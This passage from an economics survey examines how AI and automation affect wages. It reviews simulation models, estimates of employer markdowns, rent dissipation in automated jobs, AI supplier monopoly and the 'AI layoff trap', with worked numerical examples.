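In Wossnig's agent-based simulation of 2,000 households, the capital stock depends on saving. As automation proceeds, it rises from about 2.9 years of output to between 8 and 10, and competition drives the net return on capital to around zero. Capital is therefore even easier to obtain than in the EU model's long run, and this should favour wages.

The production function is a CES function with other CES functions inside it. Routine workers and robots produce one kind of output, and cognitive workers and AI computing equipment produce another. The elasticity of substitution is 0.6 within each pair and 1.2 between the two kinds of output. The automated share rises from 50% to about 95% of routine tasks and 99% of cognitive ones. The modeller chose this path in advance, so the simulation calculates its consequences rather than predicting how far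 automation will go.

Wossnig starts from factor prices equal to marginal products but sets aside a quarter of the value produced by the cognitive side for the owner of the AI model. This rent, about 13% of total output, represents what AI companies can charge above their costs, and in the main scenarios it leaves the country as a licence fee. It reduces both the pay of cognitive workers and the income from AI equipment. If both fall by the same proportion, cognitive workers receive 75% of their marginal product. An employer markdown of 1.33 would produce the same gap in payroll records, but here the seller of AI holds the market power.

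The size of the rent is an assumption loosely based on estimates of markups at American companies. Wossnig points out that the leading AI companies were still losing money, so the rent is a guess about a mature market. The rent reaches about a quarter of output if these companies' pricing power grows with automation, and approaches half if AI-run production also takes over a growing part of the economy.

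In the simulation, labour's share barely changes when competition removes the rent. This is because part of the money goes back to the owners of AI equipment, and by the time the rent matters most, machines do almost all cognitive work and cognitive wages make up almost none of national income.

New tasks for workers have a much larger effect. Labour starts with about 75% of income, and its share settles at about 40% without new tasks or about 60% if new tasks roughly balance automation. Wossnig assumes the strength of this effect rather than deriving it. Output is somewhat lower with new tasks because workers save less of their income than owners of capital do, so the economy accumulates fewer machines.

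The rent can also affect wages through the capital stock. In the main runs, the foreign owner can spend it only on domestic assets, so the money returns as investment. When Wossnig lets the owner take the whole rent abroad as goods, the capital stock and output both fall to roughly three quarters of their earlier levels. With less capital per worker, the marginal product of labour is lower, which reduces wages in addition to the rent deducted from them.

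### Five hundred runs of an occupational-task model

Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, instead varies many assumptions at once to see which ones matter. Tritsaris starts from a task model with a fixed amount of capital and labour, in which competition sets the wage equal to the marginal product of labour. As the automated share grows, the wage rises to a peak and eventually falls to zero, while labour's share falls throughout.

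The final part of that path has the same flaw as the careless 10-point calculation. The wage reaches zero because the exercise assigns every task to machines, including tasks that people would do more cheaply once their pay had fallen far enough. Firms following Tritsaris's rule, which assigns each task to whichever input is cheaper, would stop automating before that point.

The full model adds a stock of knowledge that makes machines and workers more productive. Human research and AI both add to this stock. Automation improves the AI used in research, new tasks appear, and checking ideas becomes more expensive as they accumulate. Automation also has a drawback, because it locks firms into particular equipment. In the main scenarios, with capital per worker fixed, wages rise at first as knowledge grows. They then stop moving with output and either level off or slowly decline.

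Tritsaris ran this model 500 times with different parameter values and kept the runs that stabilised. Tritsaris then ranked the parameters by how well they predicted the results, using a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Labour's share depended mainly on capital per worker. Wages depended on more parameters, mostly related to knowledge, such as the productivity of research and the cost of checking ideas. Tritsaris concludes that governments could influence wages and labour's share largely independently.

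Some of this independence comes from the algebra. Knowledge multiplies the productivity of workers and machines by the same factor, so doubling that factor doubles both the wage and output per worker. The factor therefore cancels out of labour's share, and no number of runs could show a direct effect of knowledge on that share. If knowledge improved machines more than people, the result could be quite different.

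The role of capital per worker also depends on the chosen range of σ, which here measures substitution between tasks. Tritsaris uses a central value of 2 and a range from 0.8 to 3. Most of that range is above 1, where more capital lowers labour's share. The 500 runs show how this model behaves, but they don't test whether those values describe an actual economy.

The model's accounts also don't balance. It subtracts the cost of being locked into equipment from output but calculates the wage from output before the subtraction. With constant returns, paying capital and labour their marginal products takes all of the output calculated before the subtraction, so the payments exceed what is left after it. The formulas do not specify who covers the difference.

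### Tests for a wage forecast

A modeller can find out how much of a wage forecast comes from the assumptions by changing them one at a time. Each test below is relevant to at least one of three claims that people often confuse: that the wage equals the marginal product, that labour's share is constant, and that wages rise with productivity.

Letting the Cobb-Douglas exponents change tests the assumption that labour's share is constant. In the EU benchmark, value added measured in market goods grows by 12.6% when the rental rate is fixed. If a modeller had kept the exponents constant and represented AI as a general improvement in productivity that produced the same growth, the wage would also have risen by 12.6%, instead of 2.8%. More than three quarters of that predicted rise would have come from the decision to keep the exponents constant.

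**Varying σ**, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, also concerns the constant share, and its effect on wages depends on the capital assumption. The next table uses a one-sector economy with the EU market sector's labour share of 46.1% and the same 20% saving rate, recalibrated for each value of σ. Machines then become able to do another 5% of all tasks.

| σ between tasks | Wage, fixed rental rate | Wage, fixed capital | Labour's share, fixed rental rate | Labour's share, fixed capital |
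|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.8% | −11.6% | 41.3% | 40.6% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | +2.8% | −10.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 2 | +2.8% | −4.6% | 40.5% | 43.6% |

In the long-run version, where the rental rate is fixed, workers receive the whole cost saving, as in Simon's result, so σ makes almost no difference to the wage. When capital is fixed, raising σ from 1 (Cobb-Douglas) to 2 reduces the wage loss from 10.3% to 4.6%. A modeller who varies σ only in the long-run version could wrongly conclude that the wage forecast is robust.

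Labour's share falls in every row, but a low σ can in principle prevent this in a two-sector economy, because higher wages then raise labour's share in public services, which works against the effect of automation. Bastani and co-authors prove that this rise is too small to reverse the overall fall at their EU values if spending on public services stays at the same share of the economy. Other results can be more sensitive to the modeller's assumptions. In Wossnig's sensitivity analysis, which uses an earlier version of the model with one kind of capital, the elasticity between machine tasks and human tasks explains nearly all the variation in the government's net worth.

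**Switching between fixed and elastic capital** tests whether wages rise with productivity. In the EU benchmark, output grows under both assumptions, but wages fall with fixed capital and rise with elastic capital. Reporting both extremes is useful, but it may be more useful to report how much capital must grow for wages to return to their initial level. For the benchmark shock, capital must grow by 18%, about three quarters of the increase assumed in the long-run case.

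**Adding a markdown** is the only one of the five tests that directly tests the claim that the wage equals the marginal product. A constant markdown lowers every wage by the same proportion, but it also changes what the data imply about technology. If employers pay 80% of the marginal product (a markdown of 1.25), a labour share of 46.1% means that workers do 57.6% of tasks and machines do 42%, compared with 54% for machines without a markdown. With a fixed rental rate and the same 20% saving, the benchmark shock then raises the wage by 2.1% instead of 2.8%.

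If the markdown changes during automation, the effect can be larger. An increase from 1.25 to 1.30 would turn that gain of 2.1% into a loss of 1.8%, even though the marginal product rose. The test does not show which markdown to use, so modellers have to base it on evidence from actual employers. They may need a separate figure for governments, since governments are the main employer in some occupations.

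Another test is to allow unemployment in the EU model, which assumes that everyone works, so all the damage from scarce capital appears as lower pay. If contracts or bargaining prevent the wage from falling and the capital stock is fixed, employment has to fall by 15% to raise capital per worker by the 18% needed for firms to pay the old wage. Output drops by about 7%, whereas with flexible pay it rose slightly. Those who keep their jobs still earn their marginal product. Because the wage alone would be a poor measure of how workers as a whole were doing, this test should also track total pay.

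Wossnig adds unemployment in a different way, which breaks the link with the marginal product. The simulation first calculates total pay as though everyone worked. It then records some people as unemployed, starting with the least skilled, and divides the unchanged total among those who still have jobs. Output does not fall, because machines are already doing the displaced work. If 15% of people are out of work, average pay per job is 18% higher than with full employment, and higher unemployment would raise it further.

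Under this rule, unemployment is between 10 and 20% when new tasks roughly keep up with automation. Close to half the workforce is unemployed when there are no new tasks and most displacement leads to job loss. Wossnig considers values from 10 to 50% for the fraction of displaced labour that becomes unemployed, which change the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points, and calls this fraction the least well-supported parameter in the model. With the pay rule used here, it also determines how much the remaining workers earn.

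## Are workers paid their marginal product today?

Competitive factor pricing implies that a firm paying slightly less than the going wage would lose all its workers to other firms. Real employers who pay slightly less lose some workers, often only a few, so they can profit from paying less than the marginal product. Economists have tried to measure this gap, but they can't observe marginal product directly, and their estimates vary widely with the method.

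### How an employer can pay less

Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $20 an hour, and paying 1% more would attract 2% more workers. The elasticity of labour supply to this firm, ε, is then 2. To hire a 101st worker, the firm must offer 0.5% more, or $20.10. If it pays everyone the same, the other 100 workers each get an extra 10 cents, which costs another $10. The new worker therefore costs $30.10 an hour, and the firm won't hire anyone who brings in less than that. It can stop at 100 workers and pay them $20, although the last one brings in about $30.

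The revenue that a marginal worker brings in is the *marginal revenue product of labour*, or MRPL. The firm hires until this equals the full cost of another worker:

MRPL = w + L × dw/dL = w (1 + 1/ε)

The markdown ν is the ratio of MRPL to the wage, so ν = 1 + 1/ε. In the example, ν is 1.5, and workers receive 67 cents of each dollar of MRPL. Under perfect competition, ε is infinite and ν is 1.

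*Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) reviews the research on employer power, which economists call *monopsony*, and gives three reasons why workers stay. First, there may be few employers nearby. In the simplest model of this, ν is 1 + s/η, where s is the firm's share of local employment and η is the elasticity of labour supply to the whole local market. A firm with a quarter of the jobs has a markdown of 1.25 if η is 1. Second, workers care about things other than pay, so a slightly higher wage elsewhere doesn't attract all of them. Third, searching for a job takes time, and nobody can consider every vacancy at once.

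The result depends on the firm paying all its workers the same wage. If it could pay a new worker $20.10 and leave everyone else at $20, it would keep hiring until a new worker brought in barely more than their own wage.

### Markdowns and markups in the Cobb-Douglas wage

Power over customers also lowers the wage. A firm that must cut its price to sell more earns less than the price on an additional unit of output. Let μ be the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost. The firm expands until the revenue from another unit equals its marginal cost, which is 1/μ when the price is 1. MRPL is therefore the marginal product divided by μ, and dividing again by ν gives the wage. With a Cobb-Douglas function,

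w = (1−α) Y / (L μν)

and labour's share of income is

wL/Y = (1−α) / (μν)

Take the economy with α = 1/3, K = 8, L = 1 and an output of 2. With a markup of 1.2 and a markdown of 1.25, the wage falls from 1.33 to 0.89, and labour's share from 67% to 44%. Owners of capital receive 0.56 and the remaining 0.56 is profit. A modeller now has to decide who owns the firms, which the competitive model left open. (Wossnig's licence fee for AI goes to a supplier, so it would need a separate term.)

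A markdown of 1 would not guarantee that the wage equals the marginal product, because ν compares the wage with the marginal revenue product. A firm with no power over wages but a price markup of 1.2 pays 83% of the marginal product.

### Estimates from American factories

The most widely cited estimates of ν come from Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*. They used Census Bureau records of US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2014, with about 1.4 million observations. In a competitive plant, labour's share of revenue equals the percentage by which 1% more labour raises output. If the rise in output is larger than that share, the plant must be gaining from a markup, a markdown or both. Separating them takes four steps:

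1. Estimate a production function with capital, labour, materials and energy, to find how much 1% more of each input raises output.
2. Divide the figure for materials by materials' share of revenue. If plants take the price of materials as given and can adjust the quantity freely, this ratio is μ.
3. Divide the figure for labour by labour's share of revenue, which gives μν.
4. Divide the result for labour by the result for materials, which leaves ν.

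For example, suppose 1% more materials raises output by 0.6%, and materials cost half of revenue. The markup μ is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If 1% more labour raises output by 0.36% and pay is 20% of revenue, then μν is 0.36/0.2, or 1.8, and ν is 1.8/1.2, or 1.5.

Yeh and colleagues found an average markdown of 1.53, so a worker at the average plant earns 65 cents of each marginal dollar they generate. Markdowns vary widely. In a 2019 draft, *Monopsony in the U.S. Labor Market*, Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh report a median plant markdown of 1.36 (73 cents) and industry averages from 1.15 in clothing and leather to about 2.55 in oil refining and computers. Plants that employ a larger share of local workers have higher markdowns, as the theory predicts.

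These figures leave out health and pension benefits, for which records begin only in 2002. Including them changes some of the estimates a lot, although the draft concludes that it makes little substantial difference. The median markdown falls in 16 of 18 industries, for example from 1.76 to 1.28 in food and from 1.37 to 1.08 in motor vehicles, but part of the change could come from the shorter period. In oil refining it rises from 2.39 to 3.46.

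The aggregate markdown fell by 9% between 1977 and 2002, then rose by a fifth over the next ten years, according to the *Online Appendix* to *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*. Labour's share was already falling well before 2002, so Hershbein and colleagues doubt that growing employer power was the main cause. The aggregate series ends in 2012 and the plant records in 2014, so neither covers the spread of generative AI.

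Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, also allowed for both markups and markdowns and used census data on manufacturing plants. But they let the production function change over time, and their results differ. They estimate that the markdown rose from 1 in 1972 to 2 in 2014, while markups stayed at 1. Growth in the marginal revenue product of labour sped up, and wages did not keep pace. Markdowns rose with the use of information technology but not with the concentration of local employment in fewer firms.

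Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?*, studied publicly traded US firms in most industries from 1977 to 2019 and also found rising markdowns and stable markups. Well-known earlier studies reported a large rise in markups. Ren and Zhang explain that those studies lacked separate data on labour costs and assumed that firms had no power over wages, so a rising markdown would have looked like a rising markup.

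### How a wrong production function creates a false markdown

Records show what each plant spends on labour, but the effect of 1% more labour on output has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate carries over in full to the markdown. In the example above, suppose the true effect is 0.24% rather than 0.36%. Then μν is 1.2, all of it markup, and the plant pays its workers exactly their marginal revenue product. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026), a review, notes more generally that any error in the production function or in the method of fitting it affects the estimate.

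Automation can cause this kind of error. Suppose that new machines reduce the output gain from 1% more labour from 0.24% to 0.20%. At a plant with a markup of 1.2 and no power over wages, labour's share of revenue would fall from 20% to 16.7%. An economist who kept using 0.24 would conclude that the markdown had risen from 1 to 1.2, although pay would still equal the marginal revenue product.

Economists who use a Cobb-Douglas function with constant exponents cannot avoid that mistake. Yeh and colleagues avoided it by using a *translog* function, a more flexible form in which the effect of each input depends on the quantities of all the inputs. When they repeated the calculation with Cobb-Douglas, the fall in the aggregate markdown before 2002 turned into a rise. The estimated level of the markdown also depends on their assumptions. When energy replaces materials as the input whose price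 plants are assumed not to influence, the median markdown is 0.62, which would mean that the typical plant pays about 60% more than its marginal worker brings in. They consider energy a poor choice because large users pay a lower price for it and because spending on it is small and erratic, which increases the effect of measurement errors. If plants can also push down the price of materials, the main estimates understate the markdown on labour.

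Rubens, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Estimating Factor Price Markdowns Using Production Models*, tested the method on 250 simulated firms in 50 labour markets over ten years. Each firm had a Cobb-Douglas production function and a known markdown, with wages on average 38% below the marginal revenue product. When every firm had the same exponents, the method recovered the markdown almost perfectly. They then varied labour's exponent between 1/3 and 2/3 across firms but did not use this information in the estimation. The estimated wage gap rose to 71%, equivalent to a ν of about 3.5 instead of the true value of about 1.6.

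The error arose because firms with a high labour exponent spend a larger share of revenue on pay, and the method counted this as higher wages relative to marginal product. Real firms automate at different speeds, so their exponents probably differ too. Rubens and colleagues can correct most of the error by estimating the supply of labour to each firm at the same time, but that requires data on something that changes firms' demand for workers without affecting how attractive the jobs are.

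### Measuring how readily workers leave

Economists can estimate the markdown ν without a production function by measuring ε, the elasticity of a firm's workforce with respect to its pay, and then using ν = 1 + 1/ε. Azar and Marinescu report that estimates of ε usually lie between 2 and 6. Combining these with estimates from other methods, they put the typical markdown between 1.15 and 1.5.

Small elasticities imply large markdowns, and researchers may be more likely to publish such striking results. After accounting for this, *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines earlier surveys of the evidence, concludes that firms could pay about 12% less than the marginal product (ν = 1.14).

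An elasticity measures how far an employer could push wages down, but minimum wages, union contracts or ideas of fairness may stop it from pushing them that far. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, warn that firms set wages in so many ways that it is hard to infer the actual markdown from the elasticity, or the elasticity from the markdown.

### Germany's minimum wage as a test

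Economists can use a minimum wage to check whether a measured markdown reflects employer power. The firm in the earlier example pays $20 to workers who bring in $30 at the margin. If the government sets a minimum of $24, the firm must pay everyone that much, so it can hire another person at $24 without giving the others a raise. An additional worker then costs only $24. If enough people want the jobs, the firm hires until the last worker brings in $24, and the markdown falls from 1.5 to 1.

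Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026), in *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, tested this prediction using the minimum wage that Germany introduced in 2015, which was high relative to many workers' earnings at the time. They compared the measured change in each firm's markdown with the change predicted by a monopsony model. Markdowns moved only 0–25% as much as predicted. In the example, if the markdown fell by a quarter of the predicted amount, it would still be about 1.38.

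The markdown ν is the ratio of MRPL to the wage, so if it barely moves when pay rises, measured MRPL rose almost as fast as pay. This would happen if the gap between MRPL and the wage came mostly from something other than employer power, such as the cost of hiring and firing. Faia and colleagues consider three other explanations. The markdowns may be mismeasured. The standard monopsony model may be incomplete. Or firms may have wanted to expand at the new wage but could not find enough workers, which would have kept MRPL high.

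The test covers only the part of the German labour market that the minimum wage affected, and it doesn't show that workers there earn their marginal product. The gap between pay and MRPL could be real but have another cause. A modeller could include such a gap in the wage equation as ν, but a minimum wage would not necessarily close it.

### Low pay now for higher pay later

Even a correctly measured gap between pay and marginal product in a single year can be misleading, because some employers deliberately defer pay. Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year throughout a career, earning $80,000 a year in the first half and $120,000 a year in the second. Ignoring interest, total pay equals total product, although the two differ in every year. This arrangement requires no employer power, and it encourages effort because a worker dismissed for slacking would lose the higher pay to come.

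Rubens and Silveira (2026), in *Monopsony and Backloaded Compensation*, separate deferred pay from employer power at US accounting firms. They use annual surveys for 2015–2024 of roughly 500 firms a year, none of them among the four largest. These surveys record hours, pay and client billing rates for employees at different levels of seniority, whereas most plant records give only total revenue. They still have to estimate a production function, partly because staff raise one another's revenue. For example, a partner who brings in a client creates work that junior staff can bill for.

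Rubens and Silveira found that newly hired accountants earned 38% less than their marginal revenue product, but that after about 15 years employees earned substantially more than theirs. Over a career at the firm, expected pay was 15% below expected marginal revenue product, with later years given less weight. They attribute this lifetime gap to employer power because competition would remove it.

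They also calculated how far junior staff's pay could rise before the lifetime gap closed, if senior pay and promotion rates stayed the same. That rise would shrink the gap for new hires from 38% to 22%, so employer power accounts for 42% of the original gap and deferred pay for 58%.

Deferred pay also distorts markdown estimates based on how readily workers move. The accountants chose firms mainly for what they might earn later, so their elasticity with respect to current pay was only 0.4. The formula ν = 1 + 1/ε would then give a markdown of 3.5. Their elasticity with respect to expected career pay was 5.4, which gives a markdown of 1.19, close to the lifetime estimate.

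Accounting firms promote a few people to partner and expect most others to leave. Law and consulting firms work in a similar way, but together these professional services account for only about 7% of US nonfarm employment. The data are also averages over groups of firms, which hides differences within each group. Partners who own a share of the firm earn partly as owners, which makes it harder to compare their pay with what they produce.

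For a simulation with one type of worker, the 15% figure is more useful than the 38%, because the low pay of juniors and the high pay of seniors partly cancel out across the workforce.

### What a markdown does to calibration

Modellers often set labour's exponent equal to its share of income. Rearranging the formula for labour's share gives

1−α = labour's share × μν

so that practice is correct only if μν equals 1, and competitive pay is one of the things the data were supposed to test. Felipe and McCombie's accounting-identity objection explains why a good fit would not reveal the mistake. The table assumes a labour share of 0.6 and no markup, and applies each estimate to the whole economy.

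| Source of the markdown | ν | Pay per marginal dollar | Labour exponent | Rise in output and wages if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pay | 1 | $1.00 | 0.60 | 32% |
| *Integrated analysis* | 1.14 | $0.88 | 0.68 | 25% |
| Rubens and Silveira, lifetime | 1.18 | $0.85 | 0.71 | 23% |
| Hershbein and colleagues, median plant | 1.36 | $0.73 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Yeh and colleagues, average plant | 1.53 | $0.65 | 0.92 | 6% |
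| Kirov and Traina, 2014 | 2 | $0.50 | 1.20 | not possible |

If the markdown were 1.53 everywhere, a modeller who set the labour exponent equal to labour's share of income would predict that doubling the capital stock raises wages by 32%, but the true increase would be 6%. A markdown of 2 would require a labour exponent above 1, and therefore a negative capital exponent under constant returns to scale.

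An economy-wide markdown of 1.53 is hard to believe too. Capital's exponent would be 0.08, so its owners would receive 8% of output as rent, and another 32% would be pure profit. With a capital stock worth three years of output, the rental rate would be 2.7% a year. That is less than the 5% of capital that wears out each period in the earlier examples, so investors would not replace worn-out machines. In a review of monopsony theory, Patrick Kline (2025) notes that estimates of employer power often imply implausibly large profit margins. Kline suggests that the problem might disappear if models allowed for the costs of adjusting the workforce and let the elasticity of labour supply vary.

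The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on the average markdown. If investors require a return of 4% a year on top of 5% for depreciation, the rental rate is 9%, capital receives 27% of output, and labour's exponent can be at most 0.73. With a labour share of 0.6, the markdown cannot exceed about 1.22, and any markup lowers that limit. The required return is uncertain, but this method of choosing the exponent does not assume that workers earn their marginal product.

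## Does automation change the gap between pay and marginal product?

Under a constant markdown, pay still rises and falls with the marginal product. Automation could change that by changing the markdown, for example if employers can use the threat of automation in pay talks. It could also hurt workers by moving them to jobs where they produce less, even if the wage equals the marginal product in every job.

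When an employer already has power over wages, automation can lower pay without widening the gap between pay and marginal product. The firm in the previous section paid 100 people $20 an hour although the last one brought in about $30, because hiring one more would have meant a raise for everybody. If a machine that does one worker's job becomes available for $25 an hour, a competitive firm paying $20 would not buy it. This firm would, because one more worker costs it about $30 an hour once the raises are included. It then cuts its workforce until one more worker would cost $25 in total. With an elasticity of labour supply of 2, that happens at a wage of $16.67 and about 69 workers. The marginal worker now brings in $25, so the markdown is still 1.5. Pay has fallen by 17% because the marginal product has fallen by 17%, not because the firm has gained more power over wages.

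### When machines take the best-paid jobs

Some people earn more than they could get in their next best job, and economists call the difference a *worker rent*. Union contracts, licensing rules and employers who pay extra to discourage slacking can create these rents. Extra pay for danger or scarce skills does not count.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add these rents to their task model. For workers of a given type, a job x pays

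w(x) = w × (1 + h(x))

where w is the base wage, which people earn in jobs without rents, and h(x) is the rent as a fraction of it. More people want the high-rent jobs than can have them. Firms take the pay in each job as given, so the wage equals the marginal product everywhere, but the marginal product is higher in the jobs that pay more.

Suppose ordinary jobs pay $20 an hour and one kind of job pays $27. A machine can do the $27 job for $24.

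1. The employer installs the machine and saves $3 an hour.
2. The displaced worker moves to an ordinary job and loses $7 an hour.
3. The economy gets the same work done in the automated job, plus $20 of output from the worker's new job, but has to spend $24 on the machine. It is $4 an hour worse off.

If the worker had earned $20 to begin with, no firm would have bought the machine. Rents lead firms to automate jobs that people could do at a lower true cost. Firms also tend to automate high-rent jobs first, because they save the most where pay is highest.

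Automating overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. High pay had already made employers hire too few people for those jobs, which is why another worker there was worth $27, and automation reduces their employment further.

A simulation with one type of job cannot reproduce this loss, even if its wage rule is correct. In competitive models, workers of the same type have the same marginal product everywhere, so moving a few of them between jobs leaves output unchanged.

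### Evidence from 500 groups of American workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on US data for 1980–2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US, and estimated what fraction of each group's tasks machines had taken over. Because no survey records this directly, they first used the spread of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery to estimate how much automation had reduced labour's share of income in each of 49 industries. They then assigned these losses to groups based on where each group worked in 1980 and its share of the routine work there.

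With controls for education, sex and changes in the mix of industries, a group that had lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks saw its wages fall by about 20% relative to other groups. Competitive displacement could produce such a fall without any loss of rents, so the study uses two methods to separate the effect of displacement from that of lost rents.

The first method compares people within the same group. In the lower part of a group's pay distribution, where nobody earns a rent according to the model, losing 10 percentage points of tasks to automation was associated with a fall in wages of about 16%. Between the 70th and 90th percentiles, the fall was 25–30%, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the difference to lost rents. At the very top, the fall was about as small as at the bottom, perhaps because machines could not yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

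The second method tracks which jobs people left. It identifies high-rent jobs by pay differences between industries and occupations, by how much pay people lose after a layoff, and by how rarely people quit. A low quit rate is a sign of rents because a job that pays more only to make up for bad conditions gives people no special reason to stay. By all of these measures, the groups most exposed to automation had moved out of high-rent jobs.

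Estimates of the rent in the automated jobs range from 19% to 45%, with a central value of 35%, which is the rent in the $27 job. The two methods use different information, so their rough agreement is fairly good evidence that the losses were real.

Acemoglu and Restrepo then calculated the effects on the whole economy, allowing displaced workers to compete with other groups for the remaining tasks. Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Ordinary displacement explains 42 percentage points of that, and lost rents explain the other 10. Lost rents matter much more for average pay. Without them, automation would have raised the average real wage by about 4.5% over the 36 years, but with them the gain was 0.5%. For men without a college degree, including lost rents changes the estimated effect of automation from a 2.4% fall in real wages to an 8%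 fall. Their actual real wages fell by 6.5%.

### How much of the productivity gain disappeared

The cost savings from automation raised productivity by an estimated 3% between 1980 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60–90% of this gain, depending on whether the rent was 20% or 35%.

The result also depends on how much money the machines saved. Let h be the rent in the automated jobs, compared with the average job of the same workers, and let π be the fraction of the cost that automation saves. If displaced workers do not compete with other groups for tasks, the formula for productivity simplifies, and the gain is proportional to

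(1+h)π − h

The first term is the saving on a job that costs 1+h, and the second is the output lost when the worker moves to an average job. The fraction of the saving that disappears is h/((1+h)π):

| Cost saving from automation | Rent of 20% | Rent of 35% | Rent of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 130% | 167% |
| 30% | 56% | 86% | 111% |
| 40% | 42% | 65% | 83% |

The middle row is close to the results of the full calculation. A value above 100% means that automation makes the economy less productive. With a rent of 35%, machines have to cut costs by more than 26% for productivity to rise. In the earlier example, the machine would have to cost less than $20.

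Acemoglu and Restrepo use a saving of 30% for every kind of automation. The figure comes from industrial robots, and they apply it to software and other machinery because they lack better data. Because 30% is only just above the break-even point, the finding that automation added almost nothing to productivity is much less secure than the finding that workers lost high-rent jobs. If the true saving was 40%, about a third of the gain remained.

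The estimates also may not carry over to AI. They cover 1980–2016 and rest on the assumption that machines took over only routine tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo find what they call inconclusive evidence that the loss of rents was larger in the earlier years, which would make sense if firms automated the jobs with the highest rents first. AI could start eroding rents in professions that have kept them so far, but these data cannot show how large those rents are.

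### When one company sells the AI

Suppliers of AI can have market power too. Wossnig's simulation sets aside a fixed fraction of output for the AI owner, which reduces the pay of people who work alongside AI. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, a monopolist instead chooses how much AI to produce, and some workers earn more than they would under competition.

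In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ordinary firms make final goods from two inputs, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function. The first is work that AI and replaceable workers can do equally well. The second is the work of complementary workers, such as software architects, whom AI cannot replace. Complementary workers can also take jobs building AI.

One of the paper's simulated cases is simple enough to work through. There is one unit of each type of worker, both exponents are 1/2, and only complementary workers build AI. If a fraction x of them do so and each makes A units of AI, output is

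Y = √((1 + Ax)(1 − x))

Ordinary firms are competitive, so each type of worker earns its marginal product there. Under competition, AI producers hire until the AI that another builder makes is worth only what the builder earns. A monopolist picks the x that gives it the most profit. With A = 4, the results are:

| | Before AI | Competing AI producers | AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of AI | 0 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
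| Output | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Wage of replaceable workers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Wage of complementary workers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Profit of the AI producer | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The monopolist produces less than half as much AI because each additional unit lowers the price of all the AI it sells, and hiring more builders would raise their pay.

Replaceable workers benefit because their wage still equals the price of AI, which the monopolist keeps high, though they earn less than before AI existed. Complementary workers lose because the AI company needs fewer of them, so more of them have to work in ordinary firms, where there is also less AI to work with.

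In ordinary firms, both wages still equal marginal products. The gap is inside the AI company, where a builder makes 4 units of AI that sell for 0.35 each, or 1.39 in total, but earns 0.72. Under competition, the builder's AI would sell for 1.00 in total and the builder would earn all of it. An economist who compared pay with marginal product at ordinary firms would not detect the monopoly, even though it affects everyone's wage.

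The monopoly is still a poor way to protect replaceable workers. Under competition, a government could tax complementary workers to raise replaceable workers' pay to 0.35, the same as under monopoly. Complementary workers would keep 0.90, which is more than their monopoly wage of 0.72 and the monopolist's profit of 0.12 combined. Taxing the monopolist's profit does not work as well at this stage, because the profit is less than the 0.15 that replaceable workers have lost compared with before AI. In the paper's simulation, the profit covers their loss only once A is above about 5.9.

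These comparisons hold the productivity of AI fixed. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profits would speed up AI development, which could change the result over a longer period.

### When firms lay off each other's customers

In the models so far, wages adjust until everyone has a job. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, examines what happens if displaced workers do not quickly find equally good jobs and therefore spend less. Each firm in a sector decides what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. The firm keeps all of its cost savings, but the lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the sector.

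The paper's main illustration has seven firms. A worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.30, so automating a task saves 0.70. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and the extra cost of automating one more task equals the fraction already automated. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay, and workers spend half of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces workers' income by 0.70 and the sector's sales by half of that, 0.35. The automating firm bears a seventh of the lost sales, or 0.05.

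Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, the point where the extra difficulty uses up the remaining gain of 0.70 − 0.05. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at 35%, which would raise every firm's profit and workers' income. But no firm can gain by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whatever it does.

A firm stops automating when replacing one more worker would cost it as much as the wage, which is 1. That cost consists of 0.30 for the AI, 0.65 for the difficulty of the task and 0.05 in lost sales. A worker on the marginal task is therefore worth exactly the wage to the employer, much as in a competitive model. But the same worker is worth 1.30 to all seven firms together, because the other six gain 0.30 from the worker's spending. A tax of 0.30 on each automated task would make firms take that gain into account.

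Lower wages reduce automation by making workers cheaper relative to AI, but firms still automate more than they would jointly prefer. In an extension of the model, the wage depends on slack in the labour market and not on what a worker produces, so it falls as more people lose their jobs. If it falls by 3% for every 10 percentage points of automation, firms automate 51% of tasks instead of 65%, and the wage drops to 0.85. At that wage, the firms would jointly prefer to automate only 25%, but they automate more because each bears only a seventh of the lost sales.

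This may apply only partly to a whole economy. In the growth models described earlier, people spend or invest all income, so money that moves from workers to owners still buys something. In the main version of *The AI Layoff Trap*, owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spend some of their profits there, the excess automation shrinks. It disappears if displaced workers find jobs that pay as well as their old ones, and if the new jobs pay better, firms automate too little.

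Falk and Tsoukalas argue that past layoffs caused large, lasting earnings losses, which supports their assumption that workers recover only part of their pay. They also say that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to be visible. Falling profits in industries where many firms are laying people off at once would be evidence of the effect, since cheaper production would normally raise profits.

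### Automation as a threat in pay talks

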